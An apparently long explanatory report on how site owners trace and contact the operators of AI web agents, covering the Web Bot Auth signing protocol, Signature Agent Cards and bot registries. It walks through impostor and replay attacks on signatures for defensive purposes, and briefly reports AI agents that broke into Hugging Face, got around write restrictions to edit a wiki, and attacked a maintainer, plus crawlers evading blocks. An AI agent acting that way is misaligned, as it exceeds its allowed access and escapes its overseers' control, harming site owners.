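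The DKIM signature may be enough for the guesthouse owner who keeps getting enquiries from a travel company's agent. She can open the full headers, which most mail programs hide behind a menu item such as "show original", and look for the domain in the signature. If it is the travel company's own, she has found the likely operator in about a minute. If the company sends its mail through a delivery service, she may see that service's domain instead, and she can write to the service as an intermediary.

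She learns much less if the traveller has connected an agent to a personal Gmail account. The signature then carries Google's domain, which shows that the message passed through Google's servers. Google can look up the account, but she cannot. She can reply to the account's address, but her reply may reach only the agent.

A valid signature also doesn't show who or what wrote the message, because a person and an agent using the same account produce the same kind of signature. A scammer can sign with his own domain and put somebody else's address at the top of the email, so the signature doesn't prove that the sender's address is genuine either. A separate check called DMARC compares the two domains, and many mail services show the result in the full headers. The guesthouse owner should look at that result before she accuses the travel company.

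### How many agents declare themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* has the most systematic count. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be general-purpose, publicly available, usable with little set-up, and significant in some way, such as drawing at least 10,000 online searches or having a developer worth at least $1 billion. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, as of 31 December 2025. The counts below overlap because one agent can appear in several rows.

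| What the public information showed | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |
| A stable user agent string and published IP ranges | 7 |
| A user agent string like Chrome's, with residential or local IP addresses | 6 |
| An explicit statement that the company's crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| No clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out robots) or how the agent accesses the web | 16 |
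| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

Seven in 30 is a share of products. The Index has no traffic figures, so it doesn't show what share of the agents in a site owner's logs will declare themselves. It could be most of them if the seven include the busiest agents, or hardly any if the seven are little used.

Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behave, so their counts also depend on what companies choose to publish. A company can document a user agent string and then send requests without it. Perplexity publishes strings for two of its bots, yet Cloudflare reported that the company was also using undeclared crawlers with generic identification to get around blocks. Conversely, an agent with no documentation may still send a recognisable name. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, with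 substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents.

These figures are nine months old, and newer ones are hard to find. The front page of the AI Agent Index still showed the 2025 edition on 5 June 2026, and the version of the paper for a conference later that month has the same counts.

The selection rules also excluded the kinds of agent that caused the 2026 incidents. The Index covers public products and leaves out systems a company uses only internally, such as the agents OpenAI was testing when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenClaw, the program behind the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, is not among the 30 either.

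## How does a signed request show whose agent sent it?

Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol from an IETF working group of the same name, lets website owners check signatures on web requests. An operator or platform publishes a public key at a web address and signs each request with the matching private key. As with DKIM signatures on email, the recipient can check the signature without having dealt with the sender before.

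The protocol builds on RFC 9421, an IETF standard for signing HTTP messages. The standard doesn't specify which parts of a request to sign or where a stranger can find the key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies both for bots. The working group adopted this draft on 1 September 2026, and the details may change before it becomes a standard.

### Publishing the key

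ExampleBot's operator first generates a key pair. It keeps the private key on the machines that send the bot's requests and puts the public key in a key directory, a file whose location is the same on every domain. Anyone can fetch the directory from example.com:

```
GET /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
```

The reply is in JSON, a common text format for data. With invented values, it might look like this:

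```
{
  "keys": [{
    "kty": "OKP",
    "crv": "Ed25519",
    "x": "p4WcR8sNf2TzKq6VhYx1LmD9bGu3JeAo7XiQt5ZnBvE",
    "kid": "Zk3vT9qLw0RxB7nYc5HdUe2MpSa8GfJ1oKiVt6NbXyQ",
    "use": "sig",
    "nbf": 1790812800,
    "exp": 1793491200
  }]
}
```

The entry `x` is the public key. The entries `kty` and `crv` give its type, here Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, and `use` marks it as a key for signatures. The key identifier, `kid`, is a fingerprint that anyone can compute from the public key, so in practice no two keys share one. The last two entries give when the key becomes valid and when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. This key is valid from 1 October to 1 November 2026.

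The party that publishes an agent's keys is called the signature agent, and it may be the agent's operator or its platform. To replace a key, the signature agent adds the new one to the directory and removes the old one once it has expired. The directory's address stays the same, so a site that recognised ExampleBot in October will still recognise it in November.

### Signing a request and checking it

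Suppose that ExampleBot wants to read the page about the old mill on the volunteer's wiki at 10:00 UTC on 6 October 2026. Its software first chooses which parts of the request to sign. RFC 9421 calls these parts components. At a minimum, the software must sign the name of the site it is visiting and the address of its own key directory. (It may sign the full address of the page instead of the site's name.) It writes the components out in a fixed layout, followed by some details about the signature. The resulting text is the signature base:

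```
"@authority": townhistory.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://example.com"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
  ;created=1791280800;expires=1791281100
  ;keyid="Zk3vT9qLw0RxB7nYc5HdUe2MpSa8GfJ1oKiVt6NbXyQ"
  ;tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The software signs this text with the private key and sends the request with three extra headers. (The long lines are broken here to fit the page.)

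```
GET /wiki/Old_Mill HTTP/1.1
Host: townhistory.example
User-Agent: ExampleBot/2.1 (+example.com/bot)
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://example.com"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
  ;created=1791280800;expires=1791281100
  ;keyid="Zk3vT9qLw0RxB7nYc5HdUe2MpSa8GfJ1oKiVt6NbXyQ"
  ;tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:q8Zr3LkV0nTj5YwHs9XcB2mFdP7uGeA1oRi6KtNvQy4JxWbC
  z0EhMlS3pUf8DgIaOq7VkT2rYn5HwLs9XcBjGw==:
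```

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `sig1` | A label that ties the three headers together. A request can carry several signatures, each with its own label. |
| `Signature-Agent` | The address where the site can find the key directory |
| `"@authority"` | Adds the wiki's name to the signed text, so that the signature fails at any other site |
| `"signature-agent";key="sig1"` | Adds the key directory's address to the signed text, so that nobody can substitute another |
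| `created` | When the software made the signature: 10:00:00 |
| `expires` | When the signature stops being valid: 10:05:00. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. |
| `keyid` | Which key in the directory to use. It matches `kid` above. |
| `tag` | Marks the signature as one made for Web Bot Auth. The value is always `web-bot-auth`. |
| `Signature` | The signature itself, written as text |

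The wiki's server doesn't receive the signature base. It has to rebuild it:

1. It reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches the key directory from example.com, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It finds the key whose identifier matches `keyid`.
3. It rebuilds the signature base from the request that arrived.
4. It uses the public key to check the signature against that text.
5. It checks that the current time falls between `created` and `expires`.

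If anyone has changed a signed part of the request, even by one letter, the rebuilt text differs from the original and the check fails. If example.com is down and the server has no copy of the key, the server cannot finish the check. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as "unverified" rather than "invalid", because an outage at the operator's end is not evidence of forgery.

A small wiki is unlikely to check signatures itself. A proxy in front of the site can do it, as Cloudflare intends for its customers, and Cloudflare has also published a plugin for the Caddy web server. Writing the check from scratch is fiddly because the text it rebuilds must exactly match the text that was signed. SeatGeek, a ticket seller that wrote its own check for ChatGPT agent's signatures, warns programmers not to include the query string in the path, put a second pair of quotation marks around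 the Signature-Agent value, or assume that the components always come in the same order. Its engineers found their own errors by running real requests through Cloudflare's code and comparing the results.

If the volunteer cannot check signatures yet, she can still save them. She needs the three headers and the rest of the request, plus a copy of the key directory because the operator may remove the key a few weeks later. Somebody with the right software can then check the signature later, using the time the request arrived instead of the current time. As with the From header, she may first have to change her server's log settings.

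### An impostor copies ExampleBot's name

Suppose an impostor makes 40 edits a minute under ExampleBot's user agent string but doesn't have the bot's private key. His simplest option is to leave the edits unsigned. The volunteer then knows no more about him than she would without the protocol. Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since most web requests have none.

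An unsigned request in an agent's name is probably a fake if the agent's real operator has promised to sign every request and still does. In May 2025, for example, Cloudflare quoted an OpenAI engineer as saying that the company signed all requests from Operator, its browsing agent.

The impostor could also make his own key pair, sign the edits with it and give example.com as the address of the key directory. The wiki would fetch the directory and not find his key there, so it would have no grounds for attributing the edits to example.com.

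If he gives his own address instead, such as impostor.example, the signature passes, and the wiki has correctly established that the edits belong to impostor.example. But they still arrive with ExampleBot's user agent string, which the signature doesn't have to cover. The volunteer must therefore go by the address her server verified and ignore the name in the user agent string. Otherwise she will complain to the wrong operator and mistakenly believe the signature proves her complaint.

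A badly written check could attribute an impostor's request to example.com. Suppose the server stores every key it has fetched and looks keys up by identifier alone. The impostor first sends a request that names impostor.example, and the server stores his key. He then signs a second request with the same key but names example.com. The server finds the key in its store, verifies the signature, and attributes the request to example.com. ExampleBot's operator cannot detect or prevent this, because the server never consults its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the address and the key together.

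Anyone can read a public key, so the impostor can also copy ExampleBot's key into his own directory. Jonathan Hoyland raised this risk at a working group meeting in November 2025, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). Under the current draft, the copy is of little use to the impostor. He cannot sign requests with it, and he cannot pass off ExampleBot's genuine requests as his own because their signatures cover the address example.com. The draft also recommends that a directory's server sign its replies with each key the directory lists, which the impostor cannot do with the copied key.

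### A thief reuses a genuine request

An attacker who cannot make a signature may be able to steal one and reuse it, which is called a replay attack. Over an encrypted connection, only the wiki's server and any proxy that decrypts traffic for it can read ExampleBot's request, so the attacker is most likely to get a copy from a leaked log or from somebody who works on one of those machines. He can then attach the three headers to a request of his own, but he cannot extend the expiry time, because the signature covers it.

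The table below shows which of his requests would pass the signature check. It assumes the wiki checks signatures correctly but keeps no record of those it has already seen. The right-hand column is for a signature that also covers the method (GET to read a page, POST to submit an edit) and the path (the part of the address after the site's name).

| The thief's request | Signature covers the minimum | Signature also covers method and path |
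|---|---|---|
| 10:03, reads the Old Mill page again | Passes | Passes |
| 10:03, reads a different page | Passes | Fails |
| 10:03, submits an edit | Passes | Fails |
| 10:03, reads a page on another site | Fails | Fails |
| 10:06, does any of these | Fails | Fails |

With minimum coverage, a signature that ExampleBot made to read one page is valid for any edit to the wiki until it expires. At 40 edits a minute, someone who stole it could make up to 200 edits in ExampleBot's name in five minutes. If the signature lasted the recommended maximum of 24 hours, they could make up to 57,600.

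Even a signature that covers the method and path doesn't protect the text of an edit, which travels in the body of the request, after the headers. A thief who captures a genuine edit to the Old Mill page can replace ExampleBot's text with his own, and the signature will still pass. To prevent this, ExampleBot would have to add a header called Content-Digest, which contains a fingerprint of the body, and sign that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only read pages, and an agent would have to hold each outgoing body in memory to compute the fingerprint. The extra work seems well worth it for an agent that edits wikis.

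A site can stop exact repeats of a request with a nonce, a random value that the agent includes in each signature. The site remembers the nonces it has seen and refuses any request that reuses one. The draft doesn't require agents to include a nonce, but a site may refuse a request and ask for a new signature that includes one.

A signature that covers little of the request is also weaker evidence when the volunteer asks for the agent to be stopped. Suppose she sends ExampleBot's operator the headers from one of the unwanted edits. If the signature covers only the minimum, it shows that the operator's key signed some request to her wiki at 10:00. The operator can fairly reply that someone, possibly the volunteer herself, may have attached the signature to an edit ExampleBot never made. If the signature also covers the method, the path and the fingerprint of the body, the operator can hardly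 deny that its key signed that edit.

### What a valid signature proves

When every check passes, the volunteer knows that somebody with a private key signed the covered parts of the request, and that the matching public key was at a particular web address when her server fetched it. This is much better evidence of whose agent sent the request than a user agent string. It is also better than an IP address in one respect, because the operator can keep the same key when its agents move to a different cloud.

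A signed request doesn't prove that the operator is trustworthy. Meunier and Major write that finding a key at an address "does not say that the operator of that URL is honest". A scammer can register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. He can choose a domain that looks like a well-known company's, and register another when sites begin to block it. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest bots that want sites to recognise them.

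A signature also doesn't show that the agent is behaving well or that anyone has authorised its actions. For example, an agent can sign every request it sends while making 40 unwanted edits a minute.

The standard key directory sits at a location that internet standards reserve for the domain's owner, so a request signed with a key from there can be attributed to the whole domain. But the draft also lets an agent keep its keys in a file elsewhere on a site. On a hosting service where thousands of customers have pages under one domain, that file may belong to any of them, so the volunteer should attribute the request to the full address and not to the hosting company.

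The signature does not identify the user or session behind the request. Meunier and Major leave user authentication out of the protocol, and they point out that a site could track a person whose agent had its own key. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the access of OpenAI's agent as "intermediary", which means that end users can control it. A signature from that agent identifies OpenAI, and only OpenAI can work out whose task the agent was performing.

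A request can carry more than one signature, which might one day help sites distinguish an agent's operator from its platform. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent fetches pages through another company's remote browser. The agent signs the request, and the browser company adds a signature that also covers the agent's. The site can check both signatures and identify both parties, but it still cannot tell whether Alice's agent gave the browser permission to act for it.

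Finally, the key may have been stolen, which would let the thief's agents pass as the operator's. The operator's only remedy is to remove the key from the directory, but sites with a stored copy of the directory will accept the key until that copy expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's sample directory.

If OpenAI had signed the edits on DseWiki with a key published at one of its own domains, a moderator who saved the headers could have linked the agents to the company in June. But if an operator signs requests at a gateway as they leave its network, an agent can send unsigned requests by getting around the gateway, as those agents got around their restrictions on writing.

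### From two proposals to one draft

Thibault Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, announced the first two drafts on an IETF mailing list on 15 April 2025, one on the key directory and one on signing requests. When a participant asked why he had not used DPoP, an existing way of tying an access token to a key, Meunier (2025) agreed that it could also work. He had chosen RFC 9421 because it already defined how to write out an HTTP request for signing, and nobody yet knew which parts of the request bots would need to sign.

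The following month Cloudflare publicly presented the idea, along with an alternative based on mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption behind secure web connections. Normally only the website proves its identity, by presenting a certificate. In mutual TLS the visitor presents one too, so a bot could identify itself while the connection is being set up, before it asks for a page.

A site cannot ask every visitor for a certificate, because people without one would see a confusing error that they could not skip. Cloudflare therefore proposed a flag that bots would send to signal that they have a certificate, and sites would ask only the visitors that sent the flag.

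Cloudflare prioritized message signatures over mutual TLS. Message signatures were already standardized in RFC 9421 and had working code, whereas the mutual TLS flag relied on a TLS feature that was still waiting for IETF approval. Sites also find it harder to upgrade their TLS software than to read a new header. A signature in the headers can pass through a proxy to the site behind it, while a TLS connection ends at the proxy. However, mutual TLS adds less to each request, and a thief cannot impersonate the agent by copying its headers.

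The IETF formed the Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025. Its charter (IETF, *WG Action*, 2025) covers crawlers and AI agents that act for end users, but excludes authenticating the users themselves and tracking bots' reputations. The group was to send a specification for approval by April 2026.

The group soon fell behind. At its meeting on 4 November 2025, several participants asked it to define the problem before choosing a solution, and Brian Campbell argued that mutual TLS would require fewer resources. The chairs put off the detailed proposals, and one of them acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter, according to the IETF minutes. The agenda for July 2026 gave 40 minutes each to Meunier and Major's protocol and a rival idea, anonymous authentication for bots (IETF, 2026).

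By August, Meunier and Major had merged the two original drafts into one document, which the working group adopted on 1 September. Adoption means the group has agreed to work from this text. It still has to agree on the contents and send the document for the approval the charter scheduled for April.

### Which agents sign their requests

OpenAI began signing before there was a working group. The evidence for its products comes from different times and is of different kinds:

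| Product | Evidence of signing | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Statement by an OpenAI engineer, quoted by Cloudflare | May 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | Headers that Willison captured; SeatGeek's check of real requests | August 2025 for the headers |
| Cloud browser in ChatGPT Work | OpenAI's help page for site owners | August 2026 |

OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, states that each request carries the three headers and lists chatgpt.com as the signature agent. OpenAI wrote the page mainly to keep sites from blocking the browser by mistake, but site owners can also use the signature when they want to complain about the browser.

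Willison asked ChatGPT agent to visit a page that displayed the request headers it received. The user agent string was an ordinary one for Chrome, but the signature's key identifier matched the one that SeatGeek copied from OpenAI's key directory. The signature also went beyond the minimum. It covered the method and path as well as the site's name, included a nonce and expired after an hour. Because the method and path were signed, a thief could not have turned the request into an edit, even though the signature did not cover a body.

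The Signature-Agent header was in an older format, a plain address without a label. Meunier and Major's new draft requires signers to use the labelled form but lets sites accept the old one. A site that accepts only the labelled form could therefore fail to verify a genuine request from an agent that has not updated.

Google employs one of the draft's two authors and, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, is also experimenting with signatures for an agent called Google-Agent. The explainer lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel as services that already check signatures for the sites they serve. It is a secondary source, so a site owner should confirm these claims in the companies' own documentation before relying on them.

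A company's documentation for one product also doesn't cover everything the company runs. OpenAI's help page is about a browser the company offers to customers, so a site owner can't assume the page applies to the agents that OpenAI trains and tests internally, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

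## How does a site owner get from a signature to a person?

Suppose the volunteer's server has checked the signature on one of the unwanted edits and found the key at example.com. She now knows the domain, but not whom to write to there, because a key directory holds only keys.

Guerreiro and colleagues, who work at Cloudflare and Amazon, want operators to publish the missing details in a Signature Agent Card, a JSON document that describes a signature agent and can list contact addresses. Version 04 of their proposal, dated 27 October 2026, is an individual draft that the Web Bot Auth working group has not adopted. But the group's charter, on the IETF page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, requires it to produce a standard way to convey more information about a bot. The deadline was April 2026, according to the IETF announcement of the group.

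### What a card contains

ExampleBot's card might look like this (adapted from the sample in the draft):

```
{
  "client_id": "https://example.com/bot",
  "client_name": "ExampleBot",
  "client_uri": "https://example.com/bot/about.html",
  "jwks_uri": "https://example.com/.well-known/
               http-message-signatures-directory",
  "contacts": ["mailto:bot-team@example.com"],
  "web_bot_auth": {
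    "expected-user-agent": "ExampleBot/*",
    "rfc9309-product-token": "ExampleBot",
    "rfc9309-compliance": true,
    "trigger": "crawler",
    "purpose": "search",
    "rate-control": "429",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=10rps;max=100rps",
    "ips_uri": "https://example.com/ips.json"
  }
}
```

(The long address is broken here to fit the page.)

The `client_id` is the card's web address and also serves as the agent's identifier. The `client_name` is a human-readable name. The `client_uri` links to a web page about what the agent does and how it handles the data it fetches. The `jwks_uri` is the address of the agent's public keys.

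The volunteer mainly needs `contacts`, a list of URIs for what the draft calls "reliable communication channels". A URI is an address that starts with the method for using it, such as `mailto:` for an email address or `https:` for a web page. Guerreiro and colleagues expect most contacts to be email addresses, but their May 2026 version also gave a web contact page as an example.

All five fields come from OAuth, a standard that lets people give one online service access to their account on another. Applications already use these fields to describe themselves, and an application's existing OAuth document counts as a valid card, so cards are easy to publish. For the same reason, the contact on a card may be a help desk for users who cannot log in, with staff who have never heard of the agent.

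The fields inside `web_bot_auth` are specific to bots. Several of them could help the volunteer write a better complaint:

| Field | Content | Use to the volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| `expected-user-agent` | The user agent strings the agent sends | She can compare them with her log |
| `rfc9309-product-token` | The agent's name for robots.txt | She knows which name to put in her rules |
| `rfc9309-compliance` | Whether the operator claims that the agent follows robots.txt; "false" if missing | If it is "true", she can hold the operator to it |
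| `trigger` | "fetcher" if a user starts each request, "crawler" if the agent scans on its own | A rough idea of whether a user is involved |
| `purpose` | What the operator does with the data | A search bot has no reason to edit her wiki |
| `rate-expectation` | How many requests to expect | She can tell whether the traffic is unusual for this agent |
| `ips_uri` | The address of a list of the agent's IP addresses | She can check requests that have no signature |

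The declared request rate would not help with 40 edits a minute, which is well within the sample card's average of ten requests a second, or 600 a minute. The declared purpose is more useful. If the card lists "search" and the agent is rewriting the page about the old mill, either the agent is malfunctioning or the card is wrong, and the operator should want to know in both cases.

### From the header to the mailbox

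An agent that has a card can point to it in the Signature-Agent header. It gives the card's address in place of its domain and adds a parameter, `type=cimd`, named after the OAuth document:

```
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://example.com/bot";type=cimd
```

The lookup then runs as follows:

1. The wiki's server, or a proxy in front of it, reads the address from the header and requests the card. It must not follow a redirect to another address, and it must treat any reply except a normal success (status code 200) as a failure.
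2. It compares the `client_id` in the card with the address it requested. The two must match exactly, so `https://example.com/bot/` with a slash at the end would fail.
3. It fetches the agent's public keys from the address in `jwks_uri`. (A card can contain the keys instead, but not both.) It should ignore any key that comes without proof that the publisher holds the private half.
4. It checks the signature on the request with the matching key.
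5. Somebody reads `contacts` and writes to the address.

Software can do the first four steps in a fraction of a second. Guerreiro and colleagues don't describe the fifth, and their lookup procedure ends once the site has the keys. Unless the wiki's software displays the contact somewhere, the volunteer has to find the header in her log and open the card's address in a browser, which takes a minute and no expertise. If nobody has checked the signature, the header could be fake, because an impostor can type ExampleBot's card address as easily as its user agent string.

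The exact match in step 2 stops an impostor from using an unchanged copy of ExampleBot's card at impostor.example, because the copy would still give example.com/bot as its `client_id` and the server would reject it. If the impostor changes that line, the card becomes valid, but only as the card of impostor.example. It may still have "ExampleBot" as its name and ExampleBot's mailbox as its contact, so the volunteer should rely on the card's address, not the name on it.

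The site owner should also use the card's whole address, as she would for a key file outside the standard directory. A card at hosting.example/users/4417/bot belongs to one of the host's customers, and the host would have to forward any complaint it received.

The two drafts are not quite consistent. Guerreiro and colleagues note that the protocol draft by Meunier and Major prohibits parameters such as `type=cimd`, and they assume it will allow them. But the 1 September version they cite already defines `type` and lists `cimd` as one of its values. The note may be left over from an earlier version, but a developer working from both drafts would have to guess which is right.

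The drafts agree that a site whose software doesn't support cards must ignore a header entry that points to one. The site then cannot attribute the signature to ExampleBot, even though the signature is genuine. An operator that signs requests so that sites will let its agent in therefore has a reason to keep using the plain form of the header. It could perhaps add two signatures to every request, one in each form, but this would make the headers longer.

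A plain header leads to the key directory, and version 04 provides no link from there to a card. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) introduced the card as an extended key directory, with the contacts and keys in one file, so any site that fetched the keys would have received the contacts too. The card and the directory are now separate. This makes a card easier to combine with OAuth, but an outsider who receives an ordinary signed request no longer gets a contact along with the keys.

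The format may change again. A card that followed the May 2026 version would now fail the lookup, because that version had no `client_id`. But the `contacts` field has kept its name and purpose since Cloudflare's first sample. The list of implementations in version 04 is still a placeholder, so it doesn't show how many operators publish a card.

### Using the card to ask for a stop

The card gives the volunteer somewhere to send a stop request only if the operator has filled in `contacts`, which is optional. When a site fetches a card from the card's own address, the only required field is `client_id`. Guerreiro and colleagues illustrate the lookup with a second, shorter sample card, which has no contacts.

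If there is a contact, nothing in the draft tells the operator what to do with a message. It sets no time for a reply and does not require that the person who reads the mailbox be able to stop the agent. Nor does it define a separate address for stop requests, so a plea to end 40 edits a minute may wait behind questions about search rankings. The volunteer can only put the urgency in the subject line. (Whether operators answer is a separate problem.)

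The field that comes closest to giving a site control is `rate-control`, which describes how the site can influence the agent's request rate. The draft has no settled format for it, but the examples include a delay set in robots.txt, the operator's own tool, and "429", the status code a server returns when a client has sent too many requests. If ExampleBot's card lists "429", the volunteer could set her server to return that code after the first edit in any hour, and a cooperative agent would slow down to match.

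This might well solve her problem, and faster than an email would. But like any block, it doesn't stop or slow the agent elsewhere.

A second kind of contact, reserved for urgent complaints about an agent's behaviour and with a promised response time, would serve outsiders better. The draft would allow for this because it calls for a public registry of the fields inside `web_bot_auth`. Anyone with a published specification could apply to add a field, subject to expert review. The field would still be optional, and an operator that included it on its card might not respond in the time it promised.

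### False and dead contacts

An operator writes its own card, and nobody checks it. Guerreiro and colleagues say that a valid card shows only that whoever controls the card's address published it. They forbid sites from treating the claims in the `web_bot_auth` object as verified behaviour. The `contacts` field is outside that object, but it deserves no more trust.

An operator that doesn't want complaints could list a stranger's email address on its card. The stranger would receive angry messages about an agent he has never heard of, and the site owner would wait for help from someone who can't give it. The signature doesn't protect her, because it proves only which web address published the card, not that the card is accurate.

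The site owner can compare the mailbox's domain with the card's. If a card at example.com lists bot-team@example.com, the owner of the domain controls both. An address at another domain may belong to a stranger or to an outside support company. In that case, she can also send her message to abuse@example.com and leave out anything private, such as her users' IP addresses, until somebody confirms that the agent is theirs.

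A dead contact is less harmful and probably more common. If the operator has closed the mailbox, the site owner's message bounces and she knows within minutes that she must try something else. If the mailbox still accepts messages but the only person who read it has left the company, she gets no reply and can't tell whether the team is just busy. Unlike a security.txt file, the card has no expiry date to show when a contact is out of date.

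### Registries of agents

So far the volunteer has needed a signed request to find a card. She can also look in a registry, which in this scheme is just a text file with one agent per line:

```
# Bots that have visited local history wikis
https://example.com/bot
https://crawler.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
```

Anyone may keep a registry of agents. Cloudflare suggests putting the registry file in a GitHub repository, on a file server or in an email attachment. The owners of several small wikis could share a list of the agents that have visited their sites. The draft also lets a registry require a login, so a security company could sell access to a private one.

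A site's software fetches each address and checks the content type, a label that the server attaches to its reply. If the label indicates a set of keys, the software uses them. Otherwise it treats the reply as a card and checks the `client_id` as before. In the file above, the first line leads to a card, which may list contacts, and the second line leads only to keys. Cloudflare's sample registry from 2025 lists only key directories, so under version 04 it would supply no contacts.

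Because the registry holds the addresses of cards rather than copies, a site always gets the current card. If ExampleBot's operator changes its mailbox, it edits one file. The exception is an entry that contains the whole card. Nothing then shows that the agent's operator wrote it, and its mailbox can go out of date unnoticed. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious people may enter details that are not theirs. They recommend that whoever runs a registry sign it, but the signature proves only who published the list.

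A registry could help even when the edits are unsigned. The volunteer could search its cards for one whose `expected-user-agent` matches the string in her log, then write to the contact listed there. However, someone else may have copied that string.

### What Cloudflare's directory adds

The best-documented directory of this kind is Cloudflare's BotBase, which the company describes as covering all known bots and agents (Cloudflare, 2026). It opened to Cloudflare's customers on 1 July 2026. Every bot in it also appears, with some of its details, in a public directory on the company's Radar site, according to Cloudflare's *BotBase*.

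In 2025 Cloudflare wrote that it requires a contact method from any bot that wants "verified" status. It said it wanted someone to contact if the bot's requests suddenly began to fail, or changed format and caused errors. It did not mention complaints from site owners.

Cloudflare's current documentation does not repeat the requirement for a contact method. *Verified bots* sets two conditions. The bot must identify itself reliably, through a signature, a published IP list with a stable user agent string, or reverse DNS. It must also behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt and keeping to reasonable request rates. In *BotBase for Operators*, Laxman writes that operators use the submission form to declare who operates the bot, what it does, how it uses content and how it proves its identity. He does not list a contact method, though the form may still ask for one.

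Even if Cloudflare has a contact for every verified bot, site owners cannot look it up. Cloudflare's *Bots*, the technical reference for the public directory, lists the fields in each entry. They include the operator's name, links to its website and the bot's documentation, the user agent strings and the address of the agent's keys, but not a contact. The entry for ChatGPT agent, for example, lists OpenAI as the operator and gives the address of its key directory, but no email address.

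The directory still saves the volunteer some work. An operator's name that Cloudflare has accepted is better than a name from a card, because Cloudflare tests the bot's claimed method of identification. Since August 2026 it has done much of this testing automatically. According to Laxman, the system fetches the IP list, confirms the reverse DNS record or validates the signature, and passes doubtful cases to staff. None of the checks he describes tests whether anybody answers messages. The directory also covers agents that identify themselves without signatures, which the volunteer cannot look up through the Signature-Agent header.

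Cloudflare might also act on a complaint itself. It removes services from its global allowlist for breaches of policy, such as traffic that doesn't match the disclosed purpose, which would seem to cover a search bot that edits wikis. Losing its place on the list could lead many sites to refuse the agent, which is more pressure than one volunteer can apply. But the documentation doesn't explain how a site owner would report a breach. Laxman describes a future channel for "conversation" between operators and websites, but it is for operators who want to ask websites for access.

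### The address of a platform

The most common problem may be that the signature leads to a real contact at the wrong company. For example, Cloudflare's directory lists Browser Run, a service that lets customers' agents use browsers on Cloudflare's machines. The entry names Cloudflare as the operator and marks the access as "intermediary", because other people direct the agents. A stop request sent to the address on such a platform's card would reach someone who first has to work out which customer is responsible.

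Amazon plans to narrow this gap. In 2025, Cloudflare reported that Amazon's AgentCore Browser, which runs browsers for other companies' agents, signed all its traffic with one key. Amazon intended to give each customer a separate key once the protocol matured, and Cloudflare designed the registry format partly to track these keys. A customer with its own key could also publish its own card. If the guesthouse owner from the first section ran a booking site that the travel company's agent kept visiting, she could then write to the travel company without going through its platform. She still could not identify the traveller, because the separate keys do not identify individual users, according to Cloudflare.

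Cloudflare is experimenting with another approach, in which an intermediary forwards information about the end user in a separate header so that a site can apply its rules to whoever is ultimately responsible.

### Contacts in other descriptions of agents

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different companies could pass tasks to one another, has its own "agent card". Operators use it to describe their agents, mainly so that other programs can find out what an agent can do and how to send it work. In the 2025 versions, the card had fields for the name and website of the organisation behind the agent, but none for a contact address.

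An Agent2Agent card is also hard for a site owner to find. The card describes an agent at the address where it accepts tasks, but the volunteer sees only the requests the agent sends, and nothing in an edit to her wiki would lead her to the card.

### Whom the volunteer writes to

What the volunteer can do about the 40 edits a minute depends on what came with them:

| What she has | Where it leads |
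|---|---|
| A valid signature that points to a card with a contact | The contact on the card, with a copy to abuse@ at the same domain if the mailbox is elsewhere |
| A valid signature that points to a card without a contact | The page in `client_uri`, then the domain's standard mailboxes |
| A valid signature in the plain form | The domain's standard mailboxes and security.txt, or the operator's website through Cloudflare's directory |
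| No signature, but ExampleBot's user agent string | A card or directory entry for ExampleBot, whose team can confirm or deny that the edits are theirs |
| Only an IP address | The abuse desk of the network |

In the best case, the site owner finds an email address within a minute or two of opening her log. She should save a copy of the card with the signed headers, because the operator can change or delete the card at any time and the draft provides no version history.

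On DseWiki, the moderator would have been in the bottom row for about half of the accounts. The other usernames suggested OpenAI but gave no contact address. A signed edit with a card could have given him one on 2 June, when he first deleted the pages as spam. But OpenAI had given those agents permission only to read, so whoever set up the run had no reason to expect that a wiki's moderator would need to reach them.

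## How does the operator find and stop the right agent?

Suppose somebody at bot-team@example.com reads the volunteer's message, but ExampleBot is a name shared by 5,000 agents that a platform is running for its customers. One of them is rewriting the page about the old mill. The platform won't want to stop the other 4,999, which are doing nothing wrong, at a stranger's request.

### One key for thousands of agents

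The signature on an edit doesn't show which agent made it if the platform signs every agent's requests with the same key. Sharing a key is practical because the platform can keep the private key on a few well-guarded machines, and sites have only one name to recognise. Browserbase, which provides browsers for other companies' agents, presents signing as a way to vouch for its customers' agents.

Giving each agent its own key would also be inconvenient, because agents are numerous and short-lived. Cloudflare's *Welcome to Agents Week* (2026) describes each agent as a unique instance that serves one user and runs one task. It estimates that about 24 million sessions would run at once if more than 100 million American knowledge workers had an assistant and about 15% were using it, although 15% of 100 million is only 15 million. At roughly 200 bytes per key, key directories would take up 3 gigabytes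 for 15 million keys or almost 5 gigabytes for 24 million, and many of the keys would be obsolete within hours.

### What an agent identifier adds

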